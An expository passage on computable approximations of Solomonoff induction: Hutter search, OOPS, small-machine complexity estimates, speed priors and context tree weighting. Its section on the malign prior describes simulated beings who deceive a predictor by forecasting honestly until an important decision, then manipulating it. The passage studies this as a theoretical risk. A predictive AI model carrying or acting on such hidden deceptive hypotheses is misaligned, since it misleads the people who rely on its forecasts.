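where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to evaluate the bound. Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. The textbook method takes about $2n^3$ operations for two $n\times n$ matrices, and nobody knows whether some method takes only about $n^2\log n$. If one exists, with proofs of its correctness and speed, Hutter's algorithm already matches it within a factor of five on large enough matrices.

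The constants behind "large enough" are enormous. Hutter gives $d_p$ as $40\cdot2^{l(p)+l(t_p)}$, where $l$ is length in bits, and $c_p$ as of order $40\cdot2^{l+1}\,l^2$ for a proof of $l$ bits. A 1,000-bit proof, which would fit into 125 characters, gives a $c_p$ of about $10^{309}$ steps if the constant hidden in "of order" is 1. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous". Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond $2^{500}$ have no meaning in our universe, and he regards both this algorithm and Levin search, in their pure form, as academic exercises.

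The additive automaton rule from the first section shows how far the theorem can help a predictor. In that example, seven jumps replace a million ticks of simulation. Given the plain simulator as its specification, Hutter's algorithm would eventually find a proof that the jumps give the same answer, and for a sufficiently distant tick it would be nearly as fast as the jumps. For a million ticks, however, the search for the proof would take vastly longer than the billion updates the jumps save. If an automaton has no provable shortcut, the algorithm won't find a faster method than simulation.

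### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin search solves each problem without using its solutions to earlier ones. Since each extra bit of program length doubles the search time, a solver that could refer to an earlier 50-bit solution with a 10-bit instruction would cut the search time by a factor of $2^{40}$. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) tries to speed up search by reusing earlier solutions in this way.

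OOPS solves a sequence of tasks and stores each successful program in memory that later programs can read but not change. On a new task, it spends half its time on programs that extend the most recent successful program. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which may copy stored code, edit the copy and run it. A running program may also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, which alters the search.

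An earlier method of Schmidhuber's, adaptive Levin search, raised the probability of programs that had worked. It could overfit, because a change that suited one task could slow down the search on the next. OOPS limits this slowdown by always reserving time for fresh programs. Schmidhuber states the resulting guarantee in terms of *bias-optimality*. A search is $n$-bias-optimal if it solves a task within total time $T$ whenever some solution with initial probability $P$ can be run and checked within time $P\,T/n$. For OOPS, $n$ is a small number such as 8, so if a solution with probability 1/1,000 takes one second to run and check, OOPS would solve the task within about 8,000 seconds.

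In the experiments, Schmidhuber first trained OOPS to print $k$ ones followed by $k$ twos, for $k$ up to 30, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. He then trained it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days, OOPS found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks up to 30. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has more than a billion moves. The new program reused part of the earlier one to change the instruction probabilities, which made the search about 1,000 times faster.

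A factor of 1,000 corresponds to about ten bits of program length. That is useful, but it came from a favourable sequence of tasks, and the starting language already contained instructions designed for the puzzle. OOPS also depends on being able to test a solution. *Goedel Machines* notes that it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, because there may be no time to try a behaviour and see its reward. A forecaster can at least test programs on past data, and a program that correctly predicts the next observation carries over to the next search without extra computation. Reuse has to make up for the exponential factor only when the program fails.

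### Running every small machine

For very small machines, one can do the full exponential computation once and keep the results. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and others have done this to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of short strings. They rely on Levin's coding theorem, by which a string's complexity equals, up to a constant, $-\log_2$ of the probability that a random program prints it and halts. They run all machines of a certain size, count how often each string is printed, and estimate its complexity from that frequency.

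There are $(4n+2)^{2n}$ Turing machines with two symbols and $n$ states, each started on a blank tape. Any 4-state machine that halts does so within 107 steps, so a cut-off there loses no output. In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) chose a cut-off of 500 steps for the roughly $2.66\times10^{13}$ machines with five states, although one of these was known to halt only after 47,176,870 steps. Because of symmetries, they had to run only 4/11 of the machines, which took 18 days on 25 processors. The run produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings.

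To check the 500-step cut-off, they ran $1.23\times10^{10}$ of the machines for 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted between step 500 and step 5,000. They also fitted an exponential curve to the running times, which gave a probability of about $6\times10^{-173}$ for halting after step 500. That estimate can't be right, since 50 machines in the sample did halt after step 500. The count is better evidence that the cut-off had little effect on the common strings. It is weaker evidence for the rarest strings, whose frequency is only about $10^{-9}$, because the paper's upper limit for the share of late halters in the sample is about 15 times as high.

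To forecast the next bit, we can look up the frequency of each possible continuation in the table. The string 0000 has a frequency of 0.0041 and 0001 has one of 0.0034, so about 54% of the machines that print a four-bit string beginning with 000 print another 0. The table stops at strings of about a dozen bits and will not grow much, because there are about 3,600 times as many 6-state machines as 5-state ones, and running them on the same hardware would take nearly two centuries.

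Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017), in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, measured what a shorter running time costs. They ran all 11 billion 4-state machines with four different cut-offs and counted the strings of at most 12 bits:

| Cut-off (steps) | Different strings printed |
|---|---|
| 27 | 847 |
| 54 | 1,225 |
| 81 | 1,286 |
| 107 | 1,302 |

A quarter of the maximum time was enough for 65% of the strings, and half was enough for 94%. Most of the missing strings were among the most complex.

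They also compared the frequencies with those from weaker models of computation, including finite-state transducers, which have no tape for memory, and 40,000 context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules. Generally, the more powerful the model, the more closely its ranking of strings agreed with that of the 5-state machines. The full 107-step run agreed somewhat less well than the shorter ones. They attribute this to the shorter runs containing mainly frequent strings, whose ranks settle first. Even the transducers reproduced "up to 60%" of the preference for simple strings. Cellular automata and Turing machines that never halt resembled the runs with low cut-offs, and giving them more states did not bring them closer.

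Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, objected that such estimates are "only suggestive". The coding theorem holds only up to a constant, and the constant in its proof includes the description of a complicated decoding machine, which he puts at far more than 100 bits. The experiments estimate complexities of perhaps 20 bits, so the unknown constant could be much larger than the estimates. Vitányi also found that one published version of the method gives the $i$th machine a weight proportional to $1/i$. Those weights add up to infinity, so they can't be part of a probability distribution. He prefers methods that restrict the data to a specific class of models, for which large errors can be proved improbable, or methods that compute a short list of programs guaranteed to contain one nearly as short as the shortest.

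Soler-Toscano and colleagues have good evidence that the ranking of short strings doesn't depend much on the number of states. The 4-state frequencies account for 99.2% of the variance in the 5-state frequencies of strings of three to eight bits, and the rank correlation over all shared strings is 0.93. This doesn't resolve Vitányi's objection, because two small machine models can produce similar frequencies and still differ from a universal machine. The agreement is also less exact than a forecaster would need. For some strings the two estimates of complexity differ by five bits, and an error of that size in one of two possible continuations changes the odds between them by a factor of 32.

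## Priors that lower a program's weight for slow running

In FAST, a program's Kt value determines the phase in which it finishes. The same value can also determine the program's weight in a mixture, so that a slow program counts for less than a fast one of the same length. Such a mixture is called a *speed prior*. Unlike M, it is computable, and it keeps part of M's guarantee, but computing it still takes far more time than generating the data.

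### Schmidhuber's prior and the reason for it

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), a paper on the probabilities of possible universes, introduced the first speed prior. He developed it further in *The Speed Prior* (2002). He objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he compares data in general to the files on a computer. Most files take microseconds or seconds to generate, a few take hours and very few take days.

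He turned this into a postulate: the total prior probability of all data that take more than $t$ steps to compute, by the most efficient way of computing everything, should be inversely proportional to $t$. FAST serves as the most efficient way. Each of its phases takes about twice as long as the one before, so each phase should have half the probability of the one before. This gives

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\to_i x}2^{-|p|},$$

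where the inner sum runs over the programs that print $x$ in phase $i$.

A program that finishes in one phase finishes in every later phase too, and the later terms only double its contribution. Since it first finishes in a phase numbered about $|p|+\log_2 t$, it contributes $2^{-|p|}$ through the inner sum and another $2^{-|p|}/t$ through the phase. Filan and colleagues showed that, up to a constant factor,

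$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The prior penalizes a program's length twice, which is easy to miss in the first formula. Schmidhuber's alternative definition of the prior, a random procedure called GUESS, shows why. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads, sets a time limit of $2^i$ steps, where $i$ is the number of tosses, and runs the reference machine. Whenever the machine needs another program bit, GUESS tosses the coin to supply it and halves the time limit. Ten extra program bits therefore lower the probability in two ways. The tosses have a 1/1,024 chance of producing those ten bits, and the initial time limit must be 1,024 times as long, which is 1/1,024 as likely. Every run of GUESS ends, but the average running time is infinite because each doubling of the initial time limit halves its probability.

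### The variant that counts length once

Filan and colleagues proposed a prior that follows the definition of M more closely. In M, a program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length. They replaced the length with the Kt cost:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}2^{-(|p|+\log_2 t(p,x))}=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Suppose two programs print the same data. Program A is 10 bits long and takes $2^{20}$ steps, about a million. Program B is 20 bits long and takes $2^8$ steps, or 256.

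| | Length | Steps | Weight in M | Weight in $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | Weight in $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 10 bits | $2^{20}$ | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-30}$ |
| Program B | 20 bits | $2^{8}$ | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-48}$ | $2^{-28}$ |
| Odds | | | 1,024 to 1 for A | 256 to 1 for A | 4 to 1 for B |

B is 4,096 times as fast, but A still has far more weight in $S_{\text{Fast}}$. One extra bit of length lowers a program's weight there as much as two doublings of its running time, compared with one doubling in $S_{Kt}$. If A and B disagree about the next bit and no other programs matter, the two speed priors make opposite forecasts. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is therefore a speed prior only in a qualified sense, since relative to M it lowers the weight of long programs as well as slow ones.

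Two properties justify the name for both priors. The first is Schmidhuber's postulate, as an upper limit. The $S_{Kt}$ weight of every program that takes more than $t$ steps includes a factor smaller than $1/t$, and the remaining factors of these weights sum to at most one. The strings that no program can print within a billion steps therefore have a total probability of at most a billionth.

The second property is that if some program $p$ prints the first $n$ bits within $f(n)$ steps, and $g$ grows faster than $f$, then programs that take at least $g(n)$ steps contribute a negligible share of the weight as $n$ grows. For $S_{Kt}$, the ratio of their weight to that of the fast programs is at most $2^{|p|}f(n)/g(n)$. If $p$ is 20 bits long and takes $n$ steps, and the slow programs take $n^2$, this bound is about a million divided by $n$. It is still about one after a million bits, but falls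 to about 0.1% after a billion.

### How well $S_{Kt}$ predicts

For a deterministic source, the bound follows from the definition. If a program $p$ prints the first $n$ bits in $t(n)$ steps, it alone contributes $2^{-|p|}/t(n)$ to $S_{Kt}$. The total log loss is therefore at most

$$|p|+\log_2 t(n).$$

As with M, each wrong guess adds at least one bit of log loss, so this bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. If the source runs in polynomial time, say in $n^3$ steps, the second term is $3\log_2 n$, and the number of errors grows at most logarithmically.

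The cellular automaton from the first section has a 100-bit description and takes a billion updates to produce each recorded bit. If each update is one step, the first million bits take $10^{15}$ steps, and $S_{Kt}$ makes at most about 150 wrong guesses, while M makes at most about 100. If the observer records the cell a million times less often, the description grows by 5 bits and the logarithm of the running time by 20, so the limit for $S_{Kt}$ rises only to about 175. The time penalty therefore does little harm to accuracy, and the main difficulty is the amount of computation the forecasts require.

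Part of the logarithmic term may not represent wrong forecasts. Printing $n$ bits takes at least $n$ steps, so $S_{Kt}$ gives no string of $n$ bits a probability above $1/n$. If a single program that prints one bit per step had all the weight, its contribution would be multiplied by $n/(n+1)$ at the next bit, and the remaining fraction, $1/(n+1)$, would be assigned to neither 0 nor 1. Solomonoff's correction restores this fraction by dividing by the sum of the two continuations' probabilities.

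Random sources require a longer argument, because a program that prints random data has to contain the random bits. Filan and colleagues considered every source that is *estimable in polynomial time*, meaning that a polynomial-time program can calculate a value $\nu(x)$ within a constant factor of the probability of any string $x$. This is a fairly weak requirement.

A machine can turn coin flips into samples from ν. It reads the flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and divides this range into intervals, one for each possible output. If the first output bit is 0 with probability 0.1, all numbers below 0.1 make the machine print 0 and the others make it print 1. The machine then divides the chosen interval in the same way for the second bit, and so on. The interval for a string $x$ has width $\nu(x)$. Some input of at most $-\log_2\nu(x)+2$ bits is enough to confine the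 number to this interval, so that input is a program for $x$ on this machine.

To print $n$ bits, the machine calculates about $2n$ probabilities and reads its input, all of which takes polynomial time. The reference machine can simulate it with a polynomial slowdown. It follows that

$$S_{Kt}(x)\ge\frac{\mu(x)}{g(n)}$$

for some polynomial $g$ that depends on the source. This is a weaker form of dominance. M gives each string at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, whereas for $S_{Kt}$ the fraction can shrink as the data grow. But it shrinks slowly enough that the expected extra log loss over the first $n$ bits, $D_n$, grows no faster than $\log n$.

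The rest of the argument is the same for any prior. Let $L$ be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows μ, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. The predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ loses at most

$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L\,D_n}$$

more, with $D_n$ in natural logarithms. If $D_n$ is 100 and the informed predictor makes 100,000 errors, $S_{Kt}$ makes at most about 6,500 additional ones. For a deterministic source $L$ is zero, and only the logarithmic term $2D_n$ remains. Compared with M, the price is a bound that keeps growing with the amount of data. In 2016, Filan and colleagues did not know whether one could improve it.

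### Why the proof fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$

On deterministic sources, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ does almost as well. Its log loss is at most $2|p|+\log_2 t(n)$, which limits it to about 250 wrong guesses on a million bits from the automaton, instead of 150. Doubling the program length adds only a constant, so for a polynomial-time source the number of errors still grows at most logarithmically with $n$.

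On random sources, the doubling applies to the random bits as well. The program for $x$ on the sampling machine has about $-\log_2\mu(x)$ bits, and counting them twice squares the probability:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\ge\frac{\mu(x)^2}{g(n)},$$

again for some polynomial $g$. Take 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A predictor that knows the coin has an expected log loss of about 469 bits. The argument limits $S_{Kt}$ to 469 bits plus a logarithmic term, but $S_{\text{Fast}}$ only to 938 bits plus a logarithmic term. The extra 469 bits grow in proportion to the number of tosses, and so does the resulting limit on errors. Such a limit can be useless, since no predictor makes more errors than predictions.

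Filan and colleagues suspected that the result is false for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ on random sources, but the failed proof does not settle this, and they left the question open. A rough calculation supports their suspicion, at least for probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the weights of whole strings follow the squares of their true probabilities exactly. Heads and tails would then have weights in the ratio 0.81 to 0.01, so the forecast for heads would be 98.8% instead of 90%, and more tosses would not correct it. The expected log loss would be about 0.65 bits per toss instead of 0.47. Heads would still be the likelier outcome, so guesses about the next toss would be just as accurate. If this is right, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is safer for guessing outcomes than for stating their probabilities.

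### What the two priors cost to compute

$S_{Kt}$ has the better accuracy guarantee, but $S_{\text{Fast}}$ takes much less time to compute. The table gives the time that Filan and colleagues proved sufficient to approximate each prior within a fixed percentage on $n$ bits of data. It also includes their negative result for both priors.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any data, worst case | Exponential in $n$ | Doubly exponential in $n$ |
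| Next bit of a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial in $n$ | Exponential in a power of $n$ |
| Polynomial time on all data | Impossible | Impossible |

The upper limits all come from the same algorithm, which runs the phases of FAST and adds up the weights of the programs that print the data. It can stop when the total weight it has not yet found is too small to matter. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the terms for all phases after phase $k$ add up to at most $2^{-k}$, so this limit on the remainder halves with each phase. For $S_{Kt}$, the remainder can be much larger, because if each of up to $2^{k+1}$ programs of $k+1$ bits printed the data as soon as the machine had read its code, their weights would add up to as much as $1/(k+1)$. The possible remainder therefore falls only in inverse proportion to the number of phases, while the time per phase more than doubles.

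Suppose a 10-bit program prints 1,000 bits of data in a million steps, and we want the prior within 1%. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, 47 phases are enough, or about $1.3\times10^{16}$ steps. For $S_{Kt}$, the same reasoning calls for about 200 billion phases, and the number of steps has more than 60 billion digits. (A forecast needs the prior for both continuations, and the source never prints one of them. But a short program can print the data and then add the wrong bit, which keeps the cost for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ polynomial.)

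In the table, "polynomial" leaves out a factor of about $2^{2|p|}$, which is about a million for the 10-bit program and about $10^{60}$ for a 100-bit program such as the automaton's. The computation required grows polynomially with the amount of data but exponentially with the length of the source's program. A predictor with no more computing power than its source can't use this algorithm for either prior.

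The last row of the table follows from the diagonal argument, because both priors make few errors on every deterministic source that runs in polynomial time. This leaves a wide gap between the upper and lower limits, which Filan and colleagues could not close.

A quantum computer would help somewhat. In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, Catt and Hutter (2020) relate computing a speed prior to counting problems, and they consider an exponential quantum speed-up unlikely because those problems are so hard. One of their algorithms achieves a quadratic speed-up, which reduces the time to roughly its square root, so a factor of $10^{60}$ would still be $10^{30}$. Another is exponentially faster, but only because its approximation is cruder. The probabilities are often so small that the error may be larger than the result unless the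 algorithm runs a very large number of trials.

### Fixing the limits in advance

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk found a predictor for random sources that runs in polynomial time. As Filan and colleagues describe it, for two chosen functions α and γ, a source is $(\alpha,\gamma)$-*simple* if a program can calculate the probability of any $n$-bit string within $\gamma(n)$ steps while the machine reads only $\alpha(n)$ bits of the program's code. Vovk proved that if α grows logarithmically and γ polynomially, and both are easy to compute, some polynomial-time predictor succeeds on every $(\alpha,\gamma)$-simple source.

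A count of the programs makes this plausible. If α is $2\log_2 n$, 1,000 observations allow programs of about 20 bits, and there are about a million of these. If γ is $n^2$, each runs for at most a million steps. Running all of them takes at most about $10^{12}$ steps, and this total grows only as a power of $n$.

This does not conflict with the diagonal argument, because the diagonal source for Vovk's predictor is not $(\alpha,\gamma)$-simple. But a predictor designed for sources that need $n^2$ steps may fail on one that needs $n^3$, and raising the limit to $n^3$ still leaves out sources that need $n^4$. $S_{Kt}$ covers all polynomial limits at once, so Filan and colleagues call it more general.

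That is true of the definition, but anyone with a compute budget still has to choose limits, and someone running FAST to compute $S_{Kt}$ does so by stopping after some phase. Vovk's guarantee has the advantage of applying to the predictor one actually runs. Filan and colleagues themselves suggested a mixture over a class of sources that gives less weight to sources whose probabilities take longer to compute. The accuracy proof would carry over if the sources run in polynomial time. They left open how much computation such a mixture would need.

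### Whether the data come from cheap computations

Schmidhuber's postulate is a claim about the world, and one might reject it because the world may contain processes that take a great deal of computation. A speed prior gives the output of such processes a low probability before anyone has looked at the data.

Schmidhuber based his case on the assumption that a computer program generates everything that happens. He imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs FAST to compute all possible universes. If the programmer's resources are limited, very late phases are improbable, so observers should expect to be in a universe that takes little computation. Solomonoff made a weaker assumption, requiring only the probabilities to be computable and allowing the outcomes to be truly random.

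Under the stronger assumption, the exact moment when a neutron decays, which physicists regard as random, would depend on a fast pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output only looks random. The universe would have a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ of lasting $2^n$ times as long as it has so far, unless its early states are much harder to compute than its later ones. In the Serious Science lecture, he also predicts that large-scale quantum computers able to break codes will not work well, because they would require too much computation.

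The prediction about decay would be hard to refute, and a search that found no generator would be weak evidence against the postulate. Schmidhuber suggested that perhaps nobody had systematically looked for such a generator, but he conceded that there is no known upper limit on how long a search might take, and that the program behind the universe might somehow prevent its inhabitants from discovering the generator.

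Schmidhuber replied to a milder form of the objection in *The New AI* (2003). If the postulate holds but the program behind the data is inefficient or runs on a different kind of computer, the data come from some other distribution, $S'$. Schmidhuber argued that the speed prior dominates $S'$, so the usual loss bounds limit how much worse its predictions can be than those made with $S'$. This reply allows for an inefficient program, but it still assumes that data that take long to compute are rare.

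The bounds for $S_{Kt}$ are a better answer because they hold for each source separately, without assuming which sources are common. If a deterministic source is a billion times slower than expected, the limit on wrong guesses rises by 30. The guarantee becomes useless only if the running time grows exponentially with the amount of data, since the limit exceeds $n$ for a source that takes $2^n$ steps to produce $n$ bits. One can therefore use the speed prior as a predictor without believing anything about how the universe came about. The predictions about neutrons and quantum computers, however, depend on the postulate, and the loss bounds do not support them.

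### Programs that contain manipulators

Another objection concerns M itself but may also apply to speed priors. In a 2016 blog post, the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that M gives considerable weight to programs containing intelligent beings who have a reason to manipulate M's forecasts. Xu (2020) sets out the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

M ignores running time, so a short program may simulate a whole universe for as long as necessary. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose very simple rule can produce complicated patterns. He guesses that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading one cell at intervals would together take about 16 bytes. Beings who evolved there could work out which simple ways of reading bits from their universe are programs in M. Xu also imagines a program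 that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, every hour prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise, so that people could control its output by moving iron.

The beings could then simulate other universes in which someone uses M to make an important decision. They would reproduce the data from such a universe correctly to keep their program in the mixture, then change their output when the decision depends on it. The deception adds no bits to their program, because the beings plan it inside the simulation.

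An honest program that simulates our universe has to locate the predictor's data within it, which takes many bits. The manipulators could save some of those bits by aiming only at the cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that suits the manipulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. On these figures, the manipulators would save 30 to 40 bits.

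M's error bound does not rule out such manipulation. A false forecast lowers the weight of the program that made it, but a program that leads the honest one by 40 bits can lose 40 bits more than it before their weights are equal. The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs, and manipulators would choose when to make their false forecasts.

Xu also considers the reply that manipulators with opposing aims might cancel each other out, but since weights fall exponentially with program length, one simple universe could have most of the influence. Another reply is that simulating other universes would take resources the beings could use for something else, although they might consider this worthwhile if it gave them influence over many universes.

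Wyeth (2025), previously sceptical of the malign prior argument, takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is computed inside the universe it predicts, so an honest program needs extra bits to locate the predictor. But the manipulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Their program would also lose weight over time, as opportunities to intervene passed unused. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

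*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024) raises the difficulty that the manipulators have to understand the predictor well enough to control it while using much less computation than the predictor does. A reply to the essay accepts that a manipulating program must run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor, but argues that such gaps in efficiency are common.

A time penalty might reduce the manipulators' weight, as Xu notes, because their program must run for a very long time before it makes a useful forecast. In $S_{Kt}$, a 40-bit advantage in length disappears if the manipulators' program takes about a trillion times as long as the honest one. Schmidhuber's original prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, gives less protection because it counts length twice, so the manipulators' program would have to take about $10^{24}$ times as long to lose the same advantage.

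The protection may also be weaker than these figures indicate, because the honest program might be slow too. A commenter on Wyeth's essay points out that a strict time limit will usually exclude our universe from the hypotheses, since simulating it takes too much computation. The manipulators would then compete with fast approximations of our universe, and they could use fast approximations themselves. A review published with Xu's essay argues that the attack does not depend on the details of Solomonoff induction at all. On this view, any predictor is exposed if it prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations and can reason well enough about which civilisations might be simulating it. The predictor would not have to simulate those civilisations exactly.

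None of these arguments includes a calculation of the weights, and Xu's figures are guesses. The danger is remote for a predictor that runs programs on FAST's schedule, because $10^{15}$ steps cover 43 phases and never start a program longer than 43 bits, while Xu's 16-byte universe takes 128 bits. The argument matters more for a predictor that can find complicated hypotheses with less computation than trying every program in turn.

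## Exact averaging over a restricted model class

The methods described so far run their hypotheses one at a time, so a mixture of a million programs takes about a million times as much computation as one program. If the hypotheses in a class share most of their parts, a predictor can avoid this by computing each part once and combining the results into the exact average over the whole class.

The standard example is *context tree weighting* (CTW), which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995) developed for data compression in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*. Their results carry over to prediction because a coder can use any predictor's probabilities to compress data into a file less than two bits longer than the predictor's log loss on that data.

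### Context trees and the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate

CTW is designed for sources in which the next bit depends only on the last few bits, called the *context*, and the number of bits that matter can vary. In an example from Willems and colleagues, a 1 follows another 1 with probability 0.1, whatever came earlier. After a 0, the bit before it also matters. Writing the latest bit last, a 1 follows 10 with probability 0.3 and follows 00 with probability 0.5. We can draw this source as a tree. The root is the empty context, each branching adds the bit before, and each of the three leaves, 1, 10 and 00, has its own probability that the next bit is 1.

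The predictor is given neither the shape of the tree nor the probabilities. It keeps one *context tree*, a complete binary tree with a node for every context of up to $D$ bits. Each node stores the number of zeros, $a$, and the number of ones, $b$, that have followed its context. Cutting branches off the context tree can produce any source tree of depth at most $D$, so the same counts work for all of them.

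From its counts, a node gives the next bit a probability of

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being 1. This is the *Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimate*, published in 1981. It is itself a mixture, over all possible values of the unknown probability, with a prior that favours values near 0 and 1. After a single 1 it gives another 1 a probability of 3/4, and after two it gives 5/6. The frequency counter from the section on diagonal sources, $(k+1)/(n+2)$, gives 2/3 and 3/4. On a million 0s, the KT estimate has a total log loss of about 10.8 bits and the frequency counter about 19.9. On any sequence of $n$ bits, the KT estimate loses at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits more than the best fixed probability. (For an alphabet of $m$ symbols, as in *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026), the estimate for each symbol is its count plus one half, divided by the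 total count plus $m/2$.)

### Stop here or split further

Let $P_{KT}(s)$ be the probability that the KT estimate at node $s$ gives to all the bits that have followed context $s$. CTW computes a second value for each node, starting at the bottom of the tree. At depth $D$ this value is just $P_{KT}(s)$. Everywhere else it is

$$P_w(s)=\tfrac12 P_{KT}(s)+\tfrac12 P_w(0s)\,P_w(1s).$$

The first term covers the case where the tree stops at $s$, so all bits after this context share one probability. The second covers the case where the tree splits at $s$ and also uses one earlier bit as context. The value at the root is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

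Take $D=1$, and suppose that the data are 1010 and the bit before them was 0.

| Node | Bits that followed | KT probability |
|---|---|---|
| Root (any context) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/128 |
| After a 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |
| After a 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 |

The value at the root is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{3}{128}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac38=\tfrac{3}{256}+\tfrac{18}{256}=\tfrac{21}{256}.$$

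After four bits, the split has six times the weight of the single leaf. The latest bit is 0, so the split gives 1 a probability of 5/6, while the single leaf gives it 1/2. The mixture therefore favours alternation strongly, giving 1 a probability of $\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac67\cdot\tfrac56=\tfrac{11}{14}$, or about 79%.

### Why the work grows only with depth

In a deeper tree, $P_w(0s)$ and $P_w(1s)$ are sums over smaller trees. Multiplying the two sums gives one term for every pair of a tree on one side and a tree on the other. The number of trees at each depth is therefore the square of the number at the previous depth, plus one for the tree that stops immediately. For depths 0 through 5, this gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees. At depth 5, a single multiplication covers 677 × 677 trees. At depth 48, the number of trees has about 50 trillion digits.

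Each new bit changes only the $D+1$ nodes whose contexts match the latest bits, one for each context length from 0 to $D$. A predictor of depth 48 therefore updates 49 nodes per bit, however long the sequence is. A predictor can create each node when its context first occurs, so $n$ bits of data need at most $n(D+1)$ nodes. Willems and colleagues do not account for the growing number of digits that exact arithmetic needs as the probabilities shrink.

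### The cost of not knowing the tree or its probabilities

The recursion gives a tree $S$ the prior weight $2^{-\Gamma_D(S)}$, where $D$ is the maximum depth and $\Gamma_D(S)$ is the number of nodes of $S$ above depth $D$, each of which contributes a factor of 1/2. The tree with leaves 1, 10 and 00 has five nodes, so its weight is 1/32 for any $D$ of 3 or more.

The dominance argument then bounds the regret. Let $|S|$ be the number of leaves. For every sequence of $n\ge|S|$ bits and every choice of probabilities at the leaves, the log loss of CTW exceeds that of the tree source by less than

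$$\Gamma_D(S)+|S|\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{|S|}+1\right).$$

The first term is the extra code length from not knowing the tree, and the second is the extra code length from not knowing its probabilities. For the three-leaf tree and a million bits of data, the terms are 5 bits and about 30.5 bits. The bound holds whether or not a tree source produced the data.

M's regret stays constant as the data grow, while this bound increases with $\log n$. The bound increases because it covers every real number between 0 and 1 as a possible probability, and more data distinguish between ever closer values. Jorma Rissanen proved in 1984 that hardly any method can avoid this increase, which is about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits on average for each unknown probability. According to *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011), the gap per bit between CTW's guarantee and Rissanen's limit shrinks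 in proportion to $1/n$.

The bound can be very loose on short sequences. Willems and colleagues work through an example with $D=3$, in which CTW assigns the seven bits 0110100 a probability of 95/32,768, a log loss of 8.4 bits. Their three-leaf source, with the probabilities given above, has a log loss of 7.4 bits. The regret is therefore about 1 bit, while the bound is 9.8 bits.

For large trees, the bound is useful only if there are many more bits of data than leaves. A tree that distinguishes all ten-bit contexts has 1,024 leaves, and its regret bound on a million bits is about 8,200 bits, or 0.8% of the data. A tree that distinguishes all 20-bit contexts has more leaves than there are bits of data, and its bound exceeds a million bits.

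Choosing weights of one half favours small trees. Willems and colleagues calculate that with equal weights for all trees of depth at most 8, specifying any tree would take about 150 bits. With weights of one half, the tree with a single leaf takes 1 bit and the full tree of depth 8 takes 255.

If a tree source did generate the data, the weights also give some indication of its shape. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) shows that the loss per symbol of any fixed tree converges to a constant. This constant is higher for a tree that lacks a necessary split than for the true tree, so that tree's weight falls exponentially. A tree with unnecessary splits converges to the same constant as the true tree, and its weight falls much more slowly relative to the true tree's because it has extra probabilities to estimate.

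### What no shallow tree can predict

Rathmanner and Hutter list CTW among the approximations of Solomonoff induction. Like M, CTW is a mixture that favours simple hypotheses, but its model class leaves out some very simple programs.

A short program can count in binary and print the numbers without gaps (1, 10, 11, 100, 101, …), producing 11011100101… After the leading 1, the numbers of any given length run through every combination of bits, so in the long run 0 and 1 follow each context of up to $D$ bits equally often. Every node's estimate therefore approaches one half, and CTW's log loss approaches one bit per bit of data, the same as always predicting 50%. If the program takes 100 bits, however, M makes at most about 100 wrong guesses on the same sequence.

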